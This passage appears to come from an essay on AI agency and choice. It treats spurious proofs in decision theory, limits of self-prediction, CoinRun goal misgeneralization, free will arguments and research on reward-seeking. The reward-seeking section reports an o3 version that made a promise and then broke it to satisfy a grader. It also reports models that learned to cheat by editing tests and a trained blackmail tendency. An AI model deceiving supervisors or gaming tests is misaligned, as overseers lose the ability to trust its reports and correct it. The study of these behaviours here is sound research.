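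A malicious proof searcher can cause the same failure. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The searcher can supply a valid proof that leads the agent to choose the worse option.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to replace the agent's output in the world's code with each option in turn and compare the results. The world pays 5 when the output is replaced with 5, and 10 when it is replaced with 10. This works for a single pair of banknotes, but the agents in this research are supposed to recognise other copies of themselves by reasoning, and replacing the output at one known place could miss a copy elsewhere.

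Another repair is to limit the agent's search to proofs up to a fixed length, as the programmer Vladimir Slepnev describes in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. In simple worlds, the sensible statements have short proofs that use the world's code and don't require analyzing the agent's. Slepnev's agent considers several actions even though it is deterministic and has its own complete code. It can't prove that it won't take an action, because it could then prove that the action leads to any payoff at all, and so it would take the action.

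The drawback is that someone has to choose the limit. Slepnev later complained in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that it was a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the world's code. The agent misses useful proofs if the limit is too low and may find misleading ones if it is too high. Looking for the shortest proofs first doesn't always help either. *Embedded Agency* points out that misleading proofs can also be short, and that rewriting the world's code in a more complicated but equivalent way makes the sensible proofs much longer but not the misleading ones.

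Slepnev's second model uses Vladimir Nesov's idea of "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that option immediately.

Suppose this agent could prove "if I take 10, I get 0". It can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10" from the world's code, and together these imply that it won't take 10. The new rule would then make it take 10, so it would have proved something false. If its axioms are sound, it can't prove anything false, so the misleading proof doesn't exist. The agent finds only the correct values and takes the \$10, and the new rule is never triggered.

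To be sure that no such proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement is provable. Benson-Tilsen also notes that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, that it isn't clear it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code, and that the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. He nevertheless proved that, for the simple agents he studied, the only search order that guarantees the best result has the same effect as the rule. The agent must begin by looking for a proof that each option gives the highest possible payoff. If it could prove that it won't take an option, it could also prove that this option gives the highest possible payoff, which would lead it to take an option it had proved it won't take.

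A third approach is random exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each option, however it rates that option, and learns from the results. If it takes the \$5 one time in a hundred, it loses an average of 5 cents per choice and soon learns what both notes are worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Pseudo-random numbers are good enough if the agent's reasoning has no access to the generator's starting value.

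Slight uncertainty about its own behaviour does not ensure that an agent evaluates its options correctly. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it imagines itself damaged, so it keeps going left. Exploring by actually going right would correct this belief.

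An agent that explores by acting at random can draw the wrong conclusion, because the results of taking an action at random can differ from the results of having a policy of taking it. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or might dismiss it as an anomaly. If the agent concluded that stealing pays and made it a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

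### Predicting one's own choice

These repairs prevent an agent from knowing too early what it will do. Some writers have argued that no system could fully know its own future actions anyway.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay made an argument of this sort in a 1960 paper, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, and in a lecture from the same period. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1959) imagines a scientist who can observe a man's brain and calculate what it will do next. If the scientist shows him a description of how fast he is breathing, the excitement of reading it may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this in advance. The scientist can't do the same when describing the part of the brain that will register the description, because that part changes if the man believes what he reads, and the description is then out of date.

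MacKay concluded that the description may be valid for the scientist but can't be valid for the man, who would be wrong to believe it. He called the choice logically indeterminate for the man, but didn't think this required any gap in physical causation. In a note in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he accepted that observers who don't take part might be able to predict human actions and explain them afterwards.

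The argument is stronger for a complete description of the brain than for a prediction of what someone will do. If a man would order tea whether or not he heard the prediction "you will order tea", he can correctly believe it. If he always does the opposite of what he hears, no prediction announced to him can be right. *Embedded Agency* considers both kinds of case and notes that a predictor may gain control over someone who acts as predicted. For example, if a man would order whichever drink he was told he would order, the predictor could choose his drink.

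A device that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do needs only a couple of lines of code and doesn't compare consequences. An observer can predict it perfectly as long as they don't tell it the prediction. So even if nobody can correctly tell a system what it will do, the system may not be choosing, and it may have only one possible future.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) gives a different argument, based on the theory of computation. He considers "deciders", programs that take a description of a problem and answer yes or no. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. So no general method can predict, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision or what that decision will be.

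Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considered deciders with a time limit, where failing to answer in time counts as no. Suppose a general predictor could always give a decider's answer within the same limit. We could then use it to build a contrary decider that takes any decider's number, predicts what that decider would answer when given its own number, and answers the opposite. Given its own number, the contrary decider would have to answer the opposite of what it answers. This is impossible, so any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. The same reasoning applies to a decider that tries to predict its own answers by a general method.

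These results hold for deterministic, probabilistic and quantum computers. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that they depend on idealising agents as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They also concern methods that must work for every decider, so they don't show that any particular decision is hard to predict. In the running example, a program using full minimax scores four positions before it plays B, but an observer using alpha-beta can predict the move after scoring three.

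Lloyd gives an example from his own life. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order his usual dish. His wife knew all along what he would order.

Lloyd thinks such limits explain why people believe they have free will. He proposes a test in which a system answers four questions about itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its decisions. A system that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. He points out that a simple device could be wired to give these answers, and that a system can pass without being conscious.

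If a system has to compare its options to learn the result, those options are open as far as it knows, but incompatibilists require more than that. Lloyd accepts that his results don't settle the dispute between incompatibilists and compatibilists. A compatibilist can take the results to justify a central feature of free will, and an incompatibilist can take them to explain an illusion.

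## Systems given explicit objectives by their designers

In the running example, the program applies a scoring rule written by a programmer wherever its search stops. Its explicit objective, the score its designer wrote down, is therefore also its operative evaluation, the ranking of outcomes that drives its choices. In other systems the two differ, and an explanation that cites the written objective may then be false.

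Whether an objective explains a system's choices depends on whether the system uses it when it acts, not on whether a person wrote it. Nobody wrote the millions of numbers in Stockfish's network, but the engine computes the network's score throughout its search, so changing one of those numbers can change its next move. AlphaZero uses the written values for a win, draw or loss only when its search reaches the end of a game. Everywhere else it relies on a forecast produced by training, so if its designers later changed the value of a draw, the forecast would stay the same until they retrained the network.

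### An agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. After training, the network usually receives observations but no reward, so the reward explains how the network developed but may not describe what it now pursues.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

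Moving the coin tests the explanation by changing the agent's information while holding the written reward fixed. An agent that ranked outcomes by that reward would have changed its route. If someone instead made the coin worth −10 after training, the agent would move exactly as before, because its only input is the picture on the screen.

The coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a new level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on levels where the coin had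 been moved, without receiving any reward information on those levels.

The original agent's goal is harder to identify, because "move right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behaviour. Its training method used an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

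The agent's evaluation function could be the designers' reward for the coin, the critic's high valuation of the wall, or the actor's tendency to move right. The critic looks most like an evaluation function, but only the training procedure uses it, so it would be wrong to say that the agent passed the wall because it rated the far side more highly. The actor may not rate outcomes at all. Langosco and colleagues did not test whether it had learned to compare consequences, and "it prefers to be further right" may only describe a direct reaction to the screen.

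Two of their other experiments show how training can leave an agent's objective undetermined. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. In the other, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

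### A goal stated in words

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files or running code. A user gives it a goal by typing an instruction, which the model receives as text along with the rest of its input. The written objective is therefore part of the agent's information. How the agent responds to it depends on dispositions that training has left in the model's parameters.

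Changing an agent's instruction from "fix this bug" to "delete this file" will usually change what it does, but this shows only that the agent uses its instructions. It might follow them because it ranks outcomes by what the user wants, or by what a grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, would reward. These two kinds of agent behave identically as long as graders reward what users want. Similarly, an agent that wanted the coin and one that moved right behaved identically in the original CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the right end.

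Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained models on thousands of fake articles, memos and papers about the preferences of graders, users and OpenAI's leadership, because a model simply told what its grader liked might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. (In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.) The documents covered only what each party preferred, never how a model behaved, so that a model could not just copy an example.

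Each test used two copies of a model. One copy trained on documents in which the grader prefers some feature of computer code, such as double quotation marks, while another party prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If the feature appears in a fraction $p$ of the first copy's answers and a fraction $q$ of the second copy's, the measure is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

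Each term is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a copy's code has the feature. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers tried the method on three models, one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

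They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

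| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds measure, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Only the information differs along each row, while down each column the documents stay the same and further training has changed the model. Further training is a less precise change than adding a king bonus to a chess program, because it also affects abilities. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions were just better at absorbing or remembering the documents, and concluded that this did not explain the trend on the coding tasks.

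In one transcript, selected as a clear example, the late version recalled that leadership regarded broken commitments as failures. After reasoning that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the task, it made the promise and then broke it.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

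This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it expects a grader to reward, but the trend over training comes from a single run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Either Olmo's training didn't produce the effect or the documents didn't work well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had needed many attempts to make the method reliable.

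Even a clear positive result doesn't fully identify which evaluation the model is acting on. The measure would be the same whether the model treated the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a way to avoid changes to some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training. Evidence from inside a model may help narrow these down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which changing the model's internal representation of graders altered its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

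### Why training favours some evaluations

The remedy for CoinRun was to vary the levels, separating the coin from the right-hand wall, until moving right no longer guaranteed a reward. This may not work for reward-seeking, because whatever designers reward in training, a model that correctly predicts how the grader will score it will earn the reward too.

More varied training might even make the problem worse. A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why. The report compares training to natural selection and estimates how much one batch of training strengthens a behaviour:

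$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the increase in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, $\pi$ is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is how much better than average those attempts score, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. The report tested predictions of this kind on 318 training runs and found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during that training.

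Suppose a useful habit that works in only one kind of task appears in 20% of attempts at that task, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of attempts at every task. Suppose both have the same advantage, and ignore changes in $\pi$ during training. After 100 batches of a single task, the habit has gained 20 units and reasoning about the grader has gained 1. If the 100 batches instead cover 100 different tasks, each with its own habit, every habit gains only 0.2 units, while reasoning about the grader still gains 1 because it helped in every task.

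*Physics of RL* reached this conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood develop a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Wanting to do what users intend may be another such strategy, so the prediction doesn't imply that varied training always produces reward-seekers.

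### The manipulation argument

Suppose a system's operative evaluation is exactly the one its designers intended. One might still object that its choices are really theirs. Philosophers have debated a similar worry about people, and the best-known version is due to Derk Pereboom. He describes four ways in which a man called Plum might come to kill someone for selfish reasons:

- **Button.** Just before Plum considers what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill.
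- **Programming.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this now leads inevitably to the same decision.
- **Upbringing.** Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Ordinary determinism.** Plum had a normal childhood in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature lead to the same reasoning and the same decision.

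Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. The killing fits his character, he endorses the desire behind it, and he would have acted differently if he had had certain other reasons. The argument is then:

1. Plum is not morally responsible in the button case.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects his responsibility.
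3. So Plum is not responsible in the case of ordinary determinism.
4. That case is like any human action in a deterministic world, so if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible.

Some compatibilists reject the second premise because pressing a button bypasses a person's ability to examine his own values, while someone with an ordinary upbringing can come to question what he learned. Some versions of the cases do differ in this way, but Pereboom can reduce the difference by letting the programmed Plum reflect as much as anyone else. Others say that manipulation matters because another person intends the result. Pereboom replies that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that arose by accident had affected him in the same way.

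Michael McKenna rejects the first premise. He thinks that if Plum really has all the abilities of a normal adult, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility, even in the button case. One can also run the argument backwards, starting from the ordinary Plum, who seems responsible, and concluding that the manipulated Plum is too. Incompatibilists find this hard to believe, and the argument alone can't settle which case to start from.

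The explanation of what Plum did is the same whoever is right. In all four cases he killed because of how he ranked the results he expected, and he would have acted differently with a different ranking. Likewise, the chess program with the king bonus plays A whether a programmer typed the bonus or a training procedure produced it. The origin of an evaluation matters when we ask who deserves blame or whose purpose the system serves.

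### Whose purpose is it?

Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a system can't be goal-directed unless its behaviour is of value to something. He criticises the tradition, begun by Wiener, that identifies goal-directed systems by how they behave. In this tradition, a system is goal-directed if it reaches its goal from many starting points and returns to it after disturbances. The kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water fit this description. But so does a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom from any side, and nobody thinks it has a goal.

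The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude cases like the pendulum by adding conditions, such as requiring several independent variables to govern the system. Bedau answers with two more elaborate pendulums that are no more goal-directed than a plain one. The first hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, so its motion depends on two independent variables. The second has a steel weight above a magnet, so two independent forces pull it back.

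Bedau then imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as before, but its motion now serves a goal, Bedau thinks, because it benefits the animal. He counts something as a beneficiary only if it has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs water to continue.

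If Bedau is right, a chess engine has a goal only because it serves people who want to win or to analyse games. The CoinRun agent is a harder case, since running past the coin served nobody. Bedau objects that the behavioural approach would assign a malfunctioning system the wrong goal, namely whatever state the system actually tends towards. Langosco and colleagues deliberately describe their agent that way because they needed to predict where it would go. For that purpose, "move right" is the better description, even if the agent was meant to collect coins.

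None of Bedau's pendulums works out the consequences of different options, so McCarthy's test for choice excludes them without any reference to value. But it also excludes the kidneys, so it can't replace Bedau's account of goals. The test only shows that we can recognise a choice process without first deciding whom it benefits.

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, thinks that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that these are externally imposed, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He doesn't think that having one's own purposes requires organic matter. He thinks AI systems could come to have them, and sees "tiny hints of that already", but argues that we could instead choose to develop these systems as increasingly powerful tools.

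Shea says his conclusion holds even when AI systems start pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. A goal doesn't become an agent's own merely because its designers didn't intend it, although "externally imposed" seems an odd description of a goal like the CoinRun agent's "move right", which nobody imposed. For Shea, a system's own purposes arise together with its goal-directed behaviour, in a way found in living things but not in current AI. His distinction therefore concerns where a purpose comes from, and a system's operative evaluation could be the same whether or not the purpose is its own.

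### Functional free will

Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some language-model agents already have free will in a functional sense. His three conditions for this, taken from Dennett and List, are intentional agency, alternatives and control. According to Neuroscience News, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's drones. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he concluded generative AI meets all three.

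The case for attributing choice to Voyager is stronger than for a simple chess computer, which List thought we could describe without mentioning choice. Agents like Voyager combine a language model with memory and planning. They set goals for themselves, break them into steps, and revise the steps when something goes wrong. Their behaviour would be hard to predict without referring to goals and options. Voyager's designers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, but people also choose many of their goals to serve other goals that they never chose.

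Martela's conclusion is compatible with Shea's, since a system could control its actions and choose between alternatives while serving a purpose someone else gave it. It also doesn't settle Pereboom's question, because Plum would have functional free will in all four cases.

A more practical difficulty is that a system can meet his first condition without anyone knowing its goal. The late version of o3 planned and carried out its actions, and an observer who saw it keep a promise might have concluded that it valued honesty. But the experiment with the documents showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

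### "It only did what it was designed to do"

The program that plays move B only does what its programmer designed it to do, which is to compare moves and play the best one. People often say this kind of thing to deny that a machine chose anything, but it gives no reason to deny that the program compared the moves and played the best one.

Training can work as designed and still produce a system with an objective its designers didn't intend. The training procedure for the CoinRun agent made rewarded actions more likely, as intended, but nobody designed the agent to ignore coins.

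Some traits have no connection with any objective that the designers wrote, and filtering out bad training examples often fails to remove the unwanted ones. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a stage of training in which Google's Gemini models learn from example answers produced by another model, the teacher. They examined negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to commit blackmail in a very contrived scenario. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. Those two traits came largely from the teacher, while the choice of teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

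Designers can also leave the objective out. In a small experiment reported in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a language model to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used the rating as the reward. He ran the training 60 times, 30 with each of two ways of asking. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One model came to claim human-like feelings, another became a Party loyalist, another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Because all 60 models did what the training procedure was designed to make them do, that fact can't explain the differences between them.
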